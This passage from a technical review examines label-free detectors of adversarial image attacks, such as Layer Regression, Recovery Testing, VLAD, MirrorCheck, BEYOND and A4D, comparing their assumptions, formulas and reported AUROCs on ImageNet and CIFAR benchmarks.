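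The conjecture compares quantities that don't share a scale. The last layer of a classifier holds probabilities, so no attack can change any of its values by more than 1, but the first layer has no such limit. A first-layer unit might take 27 inputs, from a 3-by-3 patch of pixels in three colours. If its weights have size 2, changing each input by 8/255 can shift its sum by 27 × 2 × 8/255, or about 1.7. An attack on a network with such a unit could succeed and still violate the conjecture. The scale of the first layer is also arbitrary, since multiplying its outputs by 100 and dividing the next layer's weights by 100 would make d₁ 100 times as large without changing any prediction.

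The 2024 version called the conjecture a theorem, but the crucial step of its proof asserted without justification that a perturbation aligned with the weights grows as it passes through the layers. Goodfellow and colleagues' arithmetic shows only that this can happen, so it was right to rename the theorem a conjecture.

Replacing the largest change with straight-line distance brings in the layer's size as well. If 100,000 values each shift by 0.01, the layer moves a distance of about 3.2. If 2,000 values each shift by 0.05, it moves only 2.2, although each value has changed five times as much. Yun and colleagues, who also compare shifts between layers, divide the squared distance by the number of values. That corrects for size but not for scale. Mumcu and Yilmaz tested their premise with a relative change that handles both:

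$$\tilde d_i = \frac{\lVert a_i(x') - a_i(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert a_i(x')\rVert_2 + \lVert a_i(x)\rVert_2}$$

The measure runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't change when a layer is rescaled. By this measure, PGD changed ResNet50's feature vector more than its first layer, as expected. But the check covers only one network and one attack, and PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed.

The detector still works despite this, because it relies only on an error in predicting a single late layer and never compares one layer's change with another's. But it does mean that experiments support Layer Regression much more than the derivation does.

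A more accurate predictor f could make a worse detector. The part of the target model between the two layers predicts the late layer perfectly, but its error is zero on every input, attacked or not, so it is useless for detection. The perceptron has to be good enough to predict the late layer on ordinary images but too crude to copy the target model's response to an attack.

The training doesn't enforce this balance, because squared error on clean images measures accuracy but not stability. The perceptron's prediction may still be stable enough when the attacker doesn't know about the detector, since such an attacker has no reason to look for changes that move the prediction. Mumcu and Yilmaz report that the AUROC falls to about 0.8 when the attacker knows about the detector and so has a reason to look for them.

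The score also leaves out the final step, from features to logits. The logits are weighted sums of the features, so tiny changes to the features can add up just as tiny changes to pixels do. Suppose the weights for two logits differ by 0.05 on each of 2,048 features, and every feature shifts by 0.02 in the direction that favors the same logit. The gap between the logits then changes by 2,048 × 0.02 × 0.05, or about 2, which is enough to reverse a close decision, although the mean squared shift in the features is only 0.0004.

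Yun and colleagues concluded that PGD and Square Attack mainly disturb the logits of a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10. When they tried to reconstruct the network's earlier layers from its last hidden layer, the pattern of errors was about as smooth for attacked images as for clean ones. This evidence is indirect, because reconstruction errors don't measure how much an attack changes the features, and Layer Regression detects PGD very well on other networks. How much an attack disturbs the features probably depends on the network and the attack's budget.

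Finally, the derivation assumes a classifier that outputs probabilities and a loss that compares them with one correct class. The algorithm needs neither, so Mumcu and Yilmaz could apply it to a speech recogniser as well as to video classifiers, with high AUROCs on both. The derivation as written doesn't justify using the algorithm on speech, though the informal idea that a small change grows large by the end of the network still makes sense there.

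### Which layers to read

If the perceptron reads a very early layer, the attack has hardly changed its input, which helps detection. But predicting the feature vector from that layer is hard, so errors on clean images are large and hide the errors caused by attacks. If the perceptron reads a layer close to the feature vector, the prediction is easy, but the attack has already changed that layer. The predicted features then move along with the real ones, as in the last row of the toy case.

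Mumcu and Yilmaz compared four choices for DeiT on CIFAR-100, using the attacks PGD and PIF. PIF spreads its changes over patches of the image. The figures are AUROCs.

| Attention layers read | PGD | PIF |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.697 | 0.744 |
| 5th, 6th and 7th | 0.867 | 0.972 |
| 8th, 13th and 17th | 0.751 | 0.746 |
| Last only | 0.567 | 0.521 |

The last attention layer is close to useless, as expected from the trade-off. The middle choices also differ widely, and only running attacks can reveal those differences. So although the perceptron trains on benign inputs alone, the choice of layers here used attacks. It also seems to have used the same test as the main comparison, where the detector for DeiT on CIFAR-100 reads layers 5 to 7 and again has AUROCs of 0.867 for PGD and 0.972 for PIF.

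On ImageNet, the detector for the same architecture uses layers 8, 13 and 17 and has an AUROC of at least 0.985 against every attack in the main comparison. The right layers evidently depend on the data as well as the model, so a defender with no attacks to test on could easily choose the wrong ones.

The recommended procedure is to pick three layers at random from the middle three fifths of the network. However, the experiments used fixed layers for each model, including some outside that range, such as the 15th of 94 in InceptionV3 and the 13th of 15 in ResNet50. The published results are therefore for chosen layers, and random ones might do worse.

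### Results on images

The main comparison covers 84 combinations of six image classifiers, two datasets and seven attacks. The attackers don't know about the detector. Layer Regression's average AUROC is 0.98. The table shows its average and lowest scores over the seven attacks, using the three-decimal figures from the 2024 version.

| Target model | ImageNet average | ImageNet lowest | CIFAR-100 average | CIFAR-100 lowest |
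|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.991 | 0.949 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| ResNet50 | 0.974 | 0.959 | 0.979 | 0.961 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.965 | 0.920 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| ViT | 0.990 | 0.972 | 0.952 | 0.846 |
| DeiT | 0.996 | 0.985 | 0.925 | 0.867 |
| LeViT | 0.981 | 0.936 | 0.970 | 0.931 |

The consistency is more impressive than the average. No combination falls below 0.84, and the same rule of flagging inputs with high errors works for every model. On ImageNet, ANDA is the hardest attack to detect for all six classifiers. It is designed to avoid tailoring its changes too closely to one model, so that they also fool others.

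The best of the six fast baselines, JPEG compression, averages 0.64. Part of the gap between these baselines and Layer Regression arises because five of them only check whether the label changes, and feature squeezing often scores clean inputs as more suspicious than adversarial ones. A slower baseline, VLAD, which compares the target model's output with that of a vision-language model, averages 0.83 over the same 84 combinations in the 2024 version. The margin is also small in some cases. For LeViT on CIFAR-100, feature squeezing has an AUROC of 0.995 against BIM, compared with 0.999 for Layer Regression.

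All seven attacks fit the detector's premise because they take many steps to raise the loss within an L∞ budget, which tends to produce the large change in late layers that the detector relies on. The comparison omits attacks that minimize the change needed to cause a misclassification, such as Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. Those attacks are the most likely to produce inputs like the toy input that stops at 2.1.

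Additional tests help a little. The AUROC is still 0.95 or 0.96 against versions of PGD with an L2 budget, and 0.98 or 0.99 against targeted versions. Against AutoAttack, it is 0.96 to 0.99 across the six models. AutoAttack includes a search for small changes, but it normally runs that search only on images where its earlier attacks failed, so nearly all its successes against an undefended classifier probably come from a version of PGD.

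Leaving out the clean images that the target model misclassifies probably helps the detector too. For VGG19 on ImageNet, only 4,257 of 10,000 images remain, and on those the model's output matches the correct label, as the derivation assumes. A model's layers are plausibly harder to predict on images it misclassifies. If so, the detector would raise more false alarms in use than in these tests. Mumcu and Yilmaz don't report detection rates at a fixed false positive rate for these tests, so the increase is hard to estimate.

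Layer Regression's AUROC for PGD on ViT stays the same as the attack budget rises from 4/255 to 128/255, and in the 2024 version, it dropped only slightly at a budget of 0.01, about 2.5/255. At 128/255, each pixel can change by half the brightness range, so the early layers are unlikely to stay close to their original values. The detector still works, which suggests that it responds to unfamiliar inputs in general and not just to changes that grow through the layers. That may help against crude attacks, but it might also cause false alarms on blurred or noisy photographs, which the comparison doesn't include.

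### Accuracy and speed against EPS-AD

EPS-AD, the diffusion-based detector that compares an image's average gradient with those of natural images, is the strongest alternative to Layer Regression in these experiments. Because EPS-AD is slow, Mumcu and Yilmaz compared the two on only 1,000 ImageNet images and three target models. Both average 0.99, with EPS-AD ranging from 0.97 to 0.99 and Layer Regression from 0.96 to 0.99, so they are about equally accurate.

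Zhang and colleagues report even better results for EPS-AD, which they designed. At a budget of 4/255, its AUROC is 1.0000 against every attack they tried on ImageNet with ResNet-50, and at least 0.999 on CIFAR-10. At 1/255, the smallest budget, it scores 0.95 to 1.00 on ImageNet, while the Mahalanobis detector falls to 0.73 to 0.88. But their iterative attacks ran for only five steps, and each test used 500 clean and 500 attacked images.

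The two groups report different results for weak attacks. Mumcu and Yilmaz found that EPS-AD became considerably less accurate when they cut PGD's budget to 4/255 on ViT. Zhang and colleagues report that it scored 1.0000 against PGD at that budget on DeiT-S, another vision transformer. EPS-AD doesn't use the target model, so the architecture alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The groups may have used different PGD settings or set up EPS-AD differently.

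EPS-AD's diffusion model trains on natural images, but Zhang and colleagues train the kernel that compares the gradients on 10,000 natural images and 20,000 FGSM images with a budget of 1/255. Mumcu and Yilmaz are therefore not quite right to describe EPS-AD as trained only on natural data. Layer Regression has the advantage of needing no attacks for training, although its designers used attacks to choose layers.

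The clearest difference is speed. On the same computer, Layer Regression took 0.0004 seconds per image and EPS-AD took 2.9998, about 7,500 times as long. The 2025 paper gives the ratio as 1.3 million. Rounding can't explain the discrepancy, since any time that rounds to 0.0004 gives a ratio between about 6,700 and 8,600. The advantage over the faster baselines is modest. Random resizing took 0.0026 seconds, about six and a half times as long.

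The 0.0004 seconds presumably covers only the perceptron, because the target model computes its hidden layers anyway. EPS-AD has to run a large diffusion model once for each level of noise, so its cost grows with the number of levels. Zhang and colleagues measured this on ImageNet against an L2 version of FGSM, with three hidden-layer detectors for comparison:

| Detector | AUROC | Seconds per image |
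|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.700 | 0.029 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.893 | 0.020 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.872 | 0.069 |
| EPS-AD, 20 noise levels | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| EPS-AD, 50 noise levels | 1.000 | 2.369 |
| EPS-AD, 50 noise levels, 128-by-128 images | 0.999 | 0.780 |

Shrinking the images or using fewer noise levels cuts EPS-AD's running time by more than half and barely lowers its AUROC. On CIFAR-10's small images, EPS-AD takes only 0.043 seconds. Its slowness is therefore a much weaker objection for small images than for large ones.

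The 2025 paper compares Layer Regression with none of the three hidden-layer detectors in this table. It mentions deep nearest neighbours as related work but excludes it as slow and hard to apply to every network. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because such detectors are Layer Regression's closest competitors. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet at 4/255, the Mahalanobis detector scored between 0.87 and 0.98 against seven attacks when trained on the attack being tested. Layer Regression scored 0.96 to 0.99 on ResNet50 without training on attacks, but mostly against larger changes to the input. Its lead over a good distance score may be far smaller than its lead over JPEG compression.

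## Recovering earlier layers from the last one

Layer Regression relies on an attack changing late layers more than early ones, but not on where between them the change grows. Yun and colleagues make the more specific "few large shifts" assumption, proposing that an attack's effect jumps at a small number of steps between consecutive layers and stays about the same size at the others. Their label-free test, Recovery Testing, rebuilds the earlier layers from the last hidden layer, the opposite direction from Layer Regression.

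### Measuring growth from layer to layer

An older view is that the change grows gradually through the network, as *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) describes it. To look for jumps, Yun and colleagues compare a clean image x with an altered version x′. They compute the average squared change per value at each layer, $d_k$, and then how much that change grows at the next layer, $A_k$:

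$$d_k = \frac{1}{D_k}\lVert z_k(x') - z_k(x)\rVert_2^2, \qquad A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k + \varepsilon_A}$$

Here $z_k$ is the output of layer k and $D_k$ is the number of values in it. The constant $\varepsilon_A$ is 0.0001 and keeps the ratio from becoming extremely large when a layer has barely changed. If the changes at five consecutive layers are 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 3.00 and 3.30, the ratios are about 1.2, 1.25, 20 and 1.1. The largest ratio is 85% of their sum.

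Some steps have high ratios for any input because layers differ in scale. The researchers therefore measured the ratios for random crops, horizontal flips and random noise, and set each step's bound three standard deviations above its average ratio. They then checked how often FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack pushed at least one ratio above its bound, using four convolutional networks on each of three datasets.

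Attacked images exceeded a bound 87.51% of the time, and images with harmless changes did so 3.57% of the time. The largest ratio made up 70% of the total growth on average. An even split across these networks' seven or eight steps would give each step about 13%.

| Dataset | Networks | Attacked images above a bound | Largest ratio's share | Most common place for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 90–98% | 76–90% | last hidden layer to logits |
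| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11, VGG-13 | 96–97% | 63–67% | last hidden layer to logits |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 83–84% | 51–60% | between the last two convolutional stages |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-11, VGG-13 | 82–84% | 78–80% | between the last two convolutional stages |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 85–86% | 71–76% | between the last two convolutional stages |
| ImageNet | VGG-11, VGG-13 | 82–84% | 53–78% | input to first stage |

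This is good evidence that most attacks grow abnormally somewhere in the network. Harmless changes rarely exceed the bounds partly because the same three kinds of change were used to set them. But no single kind exceeded the bounds in more than 9% of images for any pair, so even random noise doesn't grow the way attacks do.

The evidence that the growth is concentrated in a few places is weaker. The 70% figure covers only attacked images and uses raw ratios, which aren't corrected for scale. If a network's logits are much larger than the activations in its last hidden layer, the step between them will have the largest ratio for a harmless crop as well. Scale may also explain why the largest ratio in the ImageNet VGG networks is at the first step, where one would expect an attack to have little effect.

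About 24% of Carlini-Wagner images and 20% of AutoAttack images had no ratio above its bound, but nearly every PGD image had at least one.

How much an attack appears to change each layer depends on the measure. *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs* (Yoon, Kim and Jang, 2019) tracked attacks through five convolutional networks using the straight-line distance between clean and attacked values, divided by the number of values. This distance stayed small through the convolutional layers and rose sharply at the final layer. But dividing by the number of values makes small layers look more changed than large ones, and the final layer is small. Measured by the angle between clean and attacked values instead, the change grew gradually through the convolutional layers in three of the five networks.

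*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) also used angles, in a 12-layer vision transformer. Clean and attacked images had similar values in the first three layers, drifted apart over the next six and separated sharply in the last three. This pattern falls between gradual growth and a few jumps. The attack tried to match the final representation of another image, so a large difference at the end was guaranteed.

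### Rebuilding the layers

The ratio $A_k$ can't serve as a detector, because it requires the clean original. Recovery Testing uses only the image it receives:

1. For each chosen hidden layer k, train a small network $R_k$ to rebuild that layer's values from the last hidden layer, $z_L$. Training minimises squared error on ordinary images and needs no class labels.
2. For a new image, compute the error at each layer, $e_k = \lVert z_k(x) - R_k(z_L(x))\rVert_2^2$.
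3. Turn the errors into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function: $p_k = \exp(e_k) / \sum_j \exp(e_j)$.
4. Multiply the concentration of the errors by the logarithm of their average. With m rebuilt layers and H for entropy,

$$\mathrm{RT}(x) = \big(\log m - H(p)\big)\,\log\!\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_k e_k\Big)$$

The first factor, the concentration, is 0 when all m layers have the same error and reaches log m when one layer has the entire share. If an ordinary image has errors of 2, 2.1, 1.9 and 2 at four layers, the concentration is about 0.0025 and the score is about 0.002. If an attack raises the third error to 6 and the others are 2, the concentration is 1.12, the average error is 3 and the score is 1.24.

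When the average error is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so concentrating the errors in one layer oddly lowers the score. The errors will usually be above 1, because each is a sum over a whole layer, often with thousands of values. But the softmax then gives nearly all of the share to the largest error. With errors of 100 and 110, for example, the second is only 10% larger but gets more than 99.99% of the share.

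The size of the errors matters more for detection than their concentration. On CIFAR-10, removing the concentration factor lowered the average AUROC over five attacks by about 1 point out of 100, while removing the size factor lowered it by 10. Recovery Testing's good results therefore only weakly support the idea that an attack disturbs just a few layers.

### Backwards instead of forwards

When an attack alters an image of a cat so that the model labels it a dog, the early layers still look like those of a cat, but the last layer looks like that of a dog. Layer Regression predicts later features from the early layers and compares them with the actual features, which are dog-like instead of cat-like. Recovery Testing works in the opposite direction. It reconstructs earlier layers from the last one, which gives dog-like layers, and compares them with the actual layers, which are still cat-like.

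In the toy case where the late value is always twice the early one, the recovery network learns to halve the late value. If an attack leaves the early value at 1.1 but pushes the late one to 5, the network rebuilds the early value as 2.5, giving a squared error of 1.96. If an attack moves the two values to 2.5 and 5, the error is still zero, so predicting the early value from the late one misses this attack, just as predicting the late value from the early one does.

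Recovering earlier layers from the last one changes the source of the error on ordinary images. A large enough network could predict late layers from early ones exactly, but the last layer lacks some of the information needed to recover the earlier ones. Two photographs of dogs against different backgrounds may have almost the same last layer, in which case no recovery network can reconstruct the correct background for both.

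Yun and colleagues prove that an attack must increase the error at layer k if

$$\lVert z_k(x') - z_k(x)\rVert > 2\varepsilon + \lVert R_k(z_L(x')) - R_k(z_L(x))\rVert$$

where ε is the largest recovery error on ordinary images. In words, the real layer has to move much farther than its rebuilt version. They suppose that the rebuilt version hardly reacts to changes in the last layer, which would make the condition easy to meet. That is an awkward assumption, since a recovery network that barely reacts to the last layer would rebuild much the same thing for cats and dogs. The same inequality also works with the two movements swapped, so the error must rise if the rebuilt layer moves much farther than the real one. This fits the cat example better.

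An earlier method, *DAFAR* (2021), also checks a network backwards. It attaches a decoder to the target network's feature layers, rebuilds the input image from them and measures how far the result is from the original. Recovery Testing compares only hidden layers, so it doesn't have to reconstruct pixels or choose a measure of distance between images. But it also can't check the step from the input to the first layer or the step from the last hidden layer to the logits. In six of the 12 pairs, the largest jump was most often at one of those two steps. Recovery Testing may still detect smaller jumps elsewhere.

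### Testing the logits

Logit-layer Testing covers the final step. Like feature squeezing, it alters the image slightly, but it compares the output's response with the change in the hidden layers:

1. Learn a few image transformations, at most six, on ordinary images. Training looks for transformations that disturb the hidden layers while leaving the prediction alone.
2. Run the new image x and each transformed copy through the target model. Call the average squared change in the hidden layers Δz.
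3. Take the class ŷ that the model predicts for x. Compute Δℓ, the squared distance between the copy's class probabilities and a list with 1 for ŷ and 0 for every other class.
4. Multiply Δℓ by the entropy H of the original prediction, divide by Δz and take the logarithm. The score is the average over the transformations, where ε is a tiny constant for numerical stability:

$$\mathrm{LT}(x) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\Big[\log\big(H\,\Delta\ell^{(g)} + \varepsilon\big) - \log\big(\Delta z^{(g)} + \varepsilon\big)\Big]$$

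Suppose a transformation changes an ordinary image's probabilities from 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 to 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. Then H is 0.11 and Δℓ is 0.0014, so with a Δz of 4 the score is about −10.1. If an attacked image's probabilities change from 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 to 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05, H is 0.82 and Δℓ is 0.915, so with the same Δz the score is about −1.7. The hidden layers moved equally far in both cases, but only the attacked image's predicted class changed.

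This test needs a predicted class, class probabilities and transformations suited to images. Recovery Testing needs none of these, so it is the only part of the method that someone could apply unchanged to a model without classes.

The example also assumes that the attack leaves the model unsure. If it makes the model extremely confident, H and Δℓ are both close to zero and the score can drop below the normal range, as happens with feature squeezing.

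### The combined score

The two scores have different scales, so Yun and colleagues convert each one to its rank among the scores of ordinary images, and then to the matching point on a standard bell curve. A score higher than 97.5% of ordinary scores becomes 1.96, and a median score becomes 0. The combined score, Recovery and Logit Testing, is the sum of the squares:

$$\mathrm{RLT}(x) = \mathrm{RT}_{\mathrm{norm}}(x)^2 + \mathrm{LT}_{\mathrm{norm}}(x)^2$$

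Squaring makes unusually low scores count as much as unusually high ones. This should help detect attacks that make the model overconfident, but it would also cause false positives among ordinary images that are exceptionally stable or easy to rebuild.

Combining the tests also makes it harder for an image to be flagged on the strength of one test alone. If the two tests were independent on ordinary images, the combined score's threshold for a 5% FPR would be about 6. An image with a median score on one test would then have to be in the top or bottom 0.7% on the other to be flagged. An image that scores higher than 98% of ordinary ones on Recovery Testing gets a combined score of only 4.2 and passes, though Recovery Testing alone would have flagged it at the same FPR.

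### What label-free detection costs

The main CIFAR-10 experiments use a ResNet-110 and attackers who don't know about the detector. The perturbation budget is 0.05 for FGSM, 0.02 for PGD and 8/255 (about 0.031) for the other three attacks. The figures are AUROCs.

| Score | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery Testing | 0.9993 | 0.9689 | 0.9990 | 0.9999 | 0.8538 |
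| Logit-layer Testing | 0.9750 | 0.9861 | 0.9708 | 0.9960 | 0.9747 |
| Combined | 0.9985 | 0.9937 | 0.9991 | 0.9999 | 0.9595 |

Recovery Testing matches or beats Logit-layer Testing on three attacks but is clearly worse on Square Attack, where it ranks the attacked and ordinary inputs in the wrong order in about 15% of pairs, compared with 2.5% for Logit-layer Testing. AutoAttack also includes Square Attack but probably rarely relies on it here, because PGD alone reduces this network's accuracy to zero.

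A likely explanation is that Square Attack usually stops as soon as the label changes. The image ends up just past the boundary between two classes, where its hidden layers are still nearly normal and a small disturbance can undo the prediction. The smooth recovery errors under Square Attack fit this account, but the direct test of growth on the 12 pairs can't confirm it because that test didn't include Square Attack separately. Square Attack can also be difficult for detectors that don't use recovery errors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that a nearest-neighbour detector for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 scored 0.888 on Square Attack and 0.972 on AutoAttack, though it scored slightly lower on FGSM, at 0.880.

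Giving up the predicted class explains only part of the gap between Logit-layer Testing and Recovery Testing. When Yun and colleagues removed Δℓ, the only term in Logit-layer Testing that uses that class, the AUROC on Square Attack fell only from 0.975 to 0.959, still far above Recovery Testing's 0.854. The remaining terms were the entropy of the output and the change in the hidden layers under the transformations. So for this attack, most of the benefit comes from using the output probabilities and transforming the image. The predicted class matters more against Carlini-Wagner, where removing Δℓ cut the AUROC from 0.971 to 0.830.

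Two-layer recovery networks raised the AUROC on Square Attack by 11 points compared with five-layer ones and lowered it on PGD by 2. A simpler network evidently makes some attacks easier to detect, but finding the best depth requires attacks to test on, as does choosing the layers in Layer Regression.

As the attack budget grows, Recovery Testing generally improves and Logit-layer Testing often gets worse, so combining them gives steadier results than using either alone.

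On ImageNet, with a DenseNet-121 as the target, the results cover three attacks:

| Score | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery Testing | 0.943 | 1.000 | 0.922 |
| Logit-layer Testing | 0.962 | 0.979 | 0.941 |
| Combined | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.912 |

Recovery Testing does better on PGD here than on CIFAR-10 and worse on Carlini-Wagner, so its weaknesses depend on the network and data as well as the attack. On Carlini-Wagner, the combined score performs worse than either test alone. Square Attack isn't among the three attacks tested, so these results don't show whether Recovery Testing's main weakness also exists on larger images.

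On CIFAR-100, the label-free test, Recovery Testing, averaged 0.994 on a MobileNet and 0.986 on a ShuffleNet across FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, slightly above the combined score on both. On a ResNet-18 it averaged 0.957, below the combined score of 0.982, mainly because it did poorly on FGSM.

The detection rates are less impressive than the AUROCs. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment with every attack budget set to 8/255, the combined score at an FPR of 5% caught 99% of PGD images, 90% of Carlini-Wagner images, 89% of AutoAttack images and 85% of FGSM images. The AutoAttack result is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.9999 in the table above, which is for the same network, dataset, attack and budget. Even at an FPR of 50%, the detector caught only 93.87% of AutoAttack images, and a detector with these detection rates can't have an AUROC above about 0.96. The experiments may have used differently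 trained versions of the detector, but the near-perfect AUROC deserves some doubt until someone explains the gap.

### Size and computation

The full detector for ResNet-110 has 2.59 million parameters, about one and a half times as many as the classifier. The latent neighbourhood graph adds more than three times as many parameters as the detector, but it needs only 0.29 billion arithmetic operations per image, compared with the detector's 0.49 billion. Recovery Testing uses values the target model has already computed as its inputs. Logit-layer Testing has to run every transformed copy of the image through the target model, but one transformation worked about as well as four on CIFAR-10.

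The recovery networks can be much smaller. On CIFAR-100, shrinking them to 4% of ResNet-110's size lowered the AUROC against PGD only from 0.998 to 0.996. The drop was larger on MobileNet, from 0.974 to 0.877, when they shrank from almost twice the target's size to 7% of it. These tests used only PGD, and the results with two-layer networks show that the size of the recovery networks can affect the detection of other attacks quite differently.

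A transformer needs more preparation. For ViT-B/16, which represents an image as 197 tokens of 768 values each, Yun and colleagues divided the values from each of 11 blocks into six groups and averaged within each group. They also averaged the output of the initial image-processing layer over 14 vertical strips. This resulted in 80 recovery networks, with about a third as many parameters as the transformer. On CIFAR-10, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.951 against FGSM, 0.907 against PGD and 0.9999 against Carlini-Wagner. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC fell to 0.882 against FGSM and 0.845 against PGD, and local intrinsic dimensionality did better against FGSM, at 0.911.

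## Detectors that borrow another model's representations

Recovery Testing needs new recovery networks for every target model. A detector can avoid this by using a second, pretrained model instead of the target's layers. The second model is usually an encoder, a network that turns an input into a list of numbers called its representation. The operator can keep the same encoder when the target model changes.

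Some detectors compare the target's output with the second model's representation of the same input. This works if the attack causes the target to make an error but leaves the second model's representation mostly accurate. Others look for traces of the attack in the second model's representation, which works only if the attack disturbs that model too. These detectors would therefore fail with a second model that no attack could affect, although such a model would be ideal for the first kind.

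### Checking the output against a second model

CLIP, which most of these detectors use, learned from captioned pictures to place images and text in one shared space, as LanguageBind does, so it can measure how well a picture fits a phrase. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024), in *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models*, used it to check classifiers that name the action in a video. Their detector, VLAD, has three steps:

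1. Take 32 evenly spaced frames and measure how well each one fits the name of every action the classifier knows.
2. Average the results over the frames and convert them to probabilities, $p_c$.
3. Compare these with the classifier's own probabilities, $p_a$:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[D(p_a \,\|\, p_c) + D(p_c \,\|\, p_a)\right], \qquad D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The score is 0 when the two lists agree. VLAD-1, the version above, had an average AUROC of 0.736 over four attacks on four classifiers. VLAD-2 replaces $p_a$ with 1 for the predicted action and 0 for the others. Its average AUROC was 0.911, and its lowest was 0.837. The zeros would make the second term infinite, so the software presumably replaces them with a small number. The score then depends mainly on how little probability CLIP gives the predicted action, and the classifier's confidence no longer affects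 it.

Dropping the confidence matters because some attacks cause wrong predictions with low confidence. Under an attack that makes the video's colours flicker, a transformer classifier called MViT gave its wrong answers an average probability of only 0.39. VLAD-2 had an AUROC of 0.870 on this attack, but VLAD-1 had only 0.265, which means it usually rated clean videos as more suspicious than attacked ones. CLIP probably spreads its probability over many of the 400 actions, so its output is closer to a low-confidence wrong prediction than to a confident right one.

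VLAD requires no training and uses only clean videos to set its threshold, although Mumcu and Yilmaz ran PGD and FGSM attacks to choose among six ways of computing the score. VLAD needs a fixed list of classes whose names CLIP represents well.

A model that describes pictures in free text has no fixed list of classes. For these models, *MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) uses a text-to-image model to generate a picture from the target model's description. It then uses one or more encoders to compare the representations of the generated picture and the original. If an attack makes the target describe a dog as a red bus, the generated picture shows a bus, and the two representations differ. MirrorCheck needs no class labels, but it does use the target's whole output.

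Fares and colleagues also tried using CLIP to compare the image with the text directly, without drawing a new picture. This was right only 51% to 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They point out that models like CLIP are bad at judging how the things in a sentence relate to each other. The attacks may be another reason, since some of them use an image encoder to pull the picture's representation towards the false description, and a similar encoder may also match the picture to that description. MirrorCheck averages over several encoders in case the attacker used one of them.

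The version of MirrorCheck that picks its models at random was 93% to 99% accurate on UniDiffuser, BLIP and BLIP-2, but its accuracy fell to 85% on LLaVA, 81% on OpenFlamingo and 67% on MiniGPT-4. Three competing detectors reached 85% on MiniGPT-4. Attacked images on that model were nearly as similar to their drawings as clean ones were (0.57 versus 0.65 in one configuration). For UniDiffuser, the figures were 0.50 and 0.72.

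These accuracies, like Maag and Fischer's, are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used attacked images to choose the threshold. With equal numbers of attacked and ordinary images, an accuracy of 67% means that the detection rate exceeds the false positive rate by 34 points. For example, the detector might catch 54% of attacks while flagging 20% of ordinary images.

### Looking for the attack in the encoder

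He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, use an encoder in both ways. Their detector, BEYOND, relies on self-supervised learning, in which an encoder learns without labels. In this case it learns to give a picture and altered copies of it similar representations. BEYOND makes 50 copies of each new image by cropping, flipping and recolouring it, and applies two tests:

- **Label consistency** counts the copies that receive the label the target gave the original image. A small classifier attached to the encoder labels the copies, so this test needs class labels for fitting and a predicted label for scoring.
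- **Representation similarity** counts the copies whose representations are close to the original's. It needs no labels and doesn't use the target.

BEYOND rejects the image if either count is too low, and it sets both thresholds on clean images.

The second test depends on the attack affecting the original more than its copies. Let ε be the shift that the attack causes in the image's representation, and m the shift it causes in a copy's. The encoder puts a clean image and its copy at nearly the same point, so after the attack their distance is at least about

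$$\lVert \varepsilon \rVert - \lVert m \rVert$$

If the attack moves the original's representation by 1.0 and the altered copy's by 0.4, the two end up at least 0.6 apart. He and colleagues assume without proof that an attack on the target moves the encoder's representation a long way and that altering the image weakens the effect. If the attack didn't affect the encoder, both shifts would be zero and this test would miss it. The label test should then catch it, because the encoder would still support the correct label.

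On CIFAR-10, BEYOND's AUROC was between 0.989 and 0.993 against FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, AutoAttack and Square Attack. Yun and colleagues tested their combined score on the same type of classifier. Its AUROC was slightly higher on the first four attacks but only 0.960 on Square Attack. BEYOND may do better on Square Attack because it doesn't rely on the target's hidden layers.

The detection rates are lower than one might expect from these AUROCs. At an FPR of 5% and a budget of 8/255, BEYOND caught 83% to 93% of attacks on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it caught 90% of PGD images but only 61% of FGSM images. One difficulty on ImageNet is that the classifier attached to the encoder is right 68.3% of the time and the target model 80.9%, so they must disagree on at least 12.6% of clean images. The label test therefore has to allow a lot of disagreement to keep its FPR at 5%.

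Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, don't use the target at all. Their detector, A4D, measures how well an image fits ten fixed phrases, such as "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels":

1. Compute CLIP's similarity between each phrase and 200 clean images. Record the average and standard deviation for each phrase.
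2. Use principal component analysis to find the weighting of the ten phrases, $v_1$, along which the clean images differ most.
3. For a new image, convert each similarity to a number of standard deviations from the clean average, giving a list u. The score is $u^{\mathsf T} v_1$.

Suppose there were only two phrases, each with a weight of 0.71. If an image's similarities were 3 and 2 standard deviations above average, its score would be about 3.5.

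It isn't obvious why attacks should stand out along $v_1$, the direction in which clean images vary most. The sign of $v_1$ is also arbitrary in principal component analysis, so clean images alone can't show whether attacks will score high or low. If most of the weights have the same sign, the meaning of the phrases suggests an answer.

The table gives AUROCs on Tiny-ImageNet. The wavelet method estimates how noisy an image is from its pixels.

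| Target model | Detector | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | A4D | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.780 | 0.776 | 0.936 |
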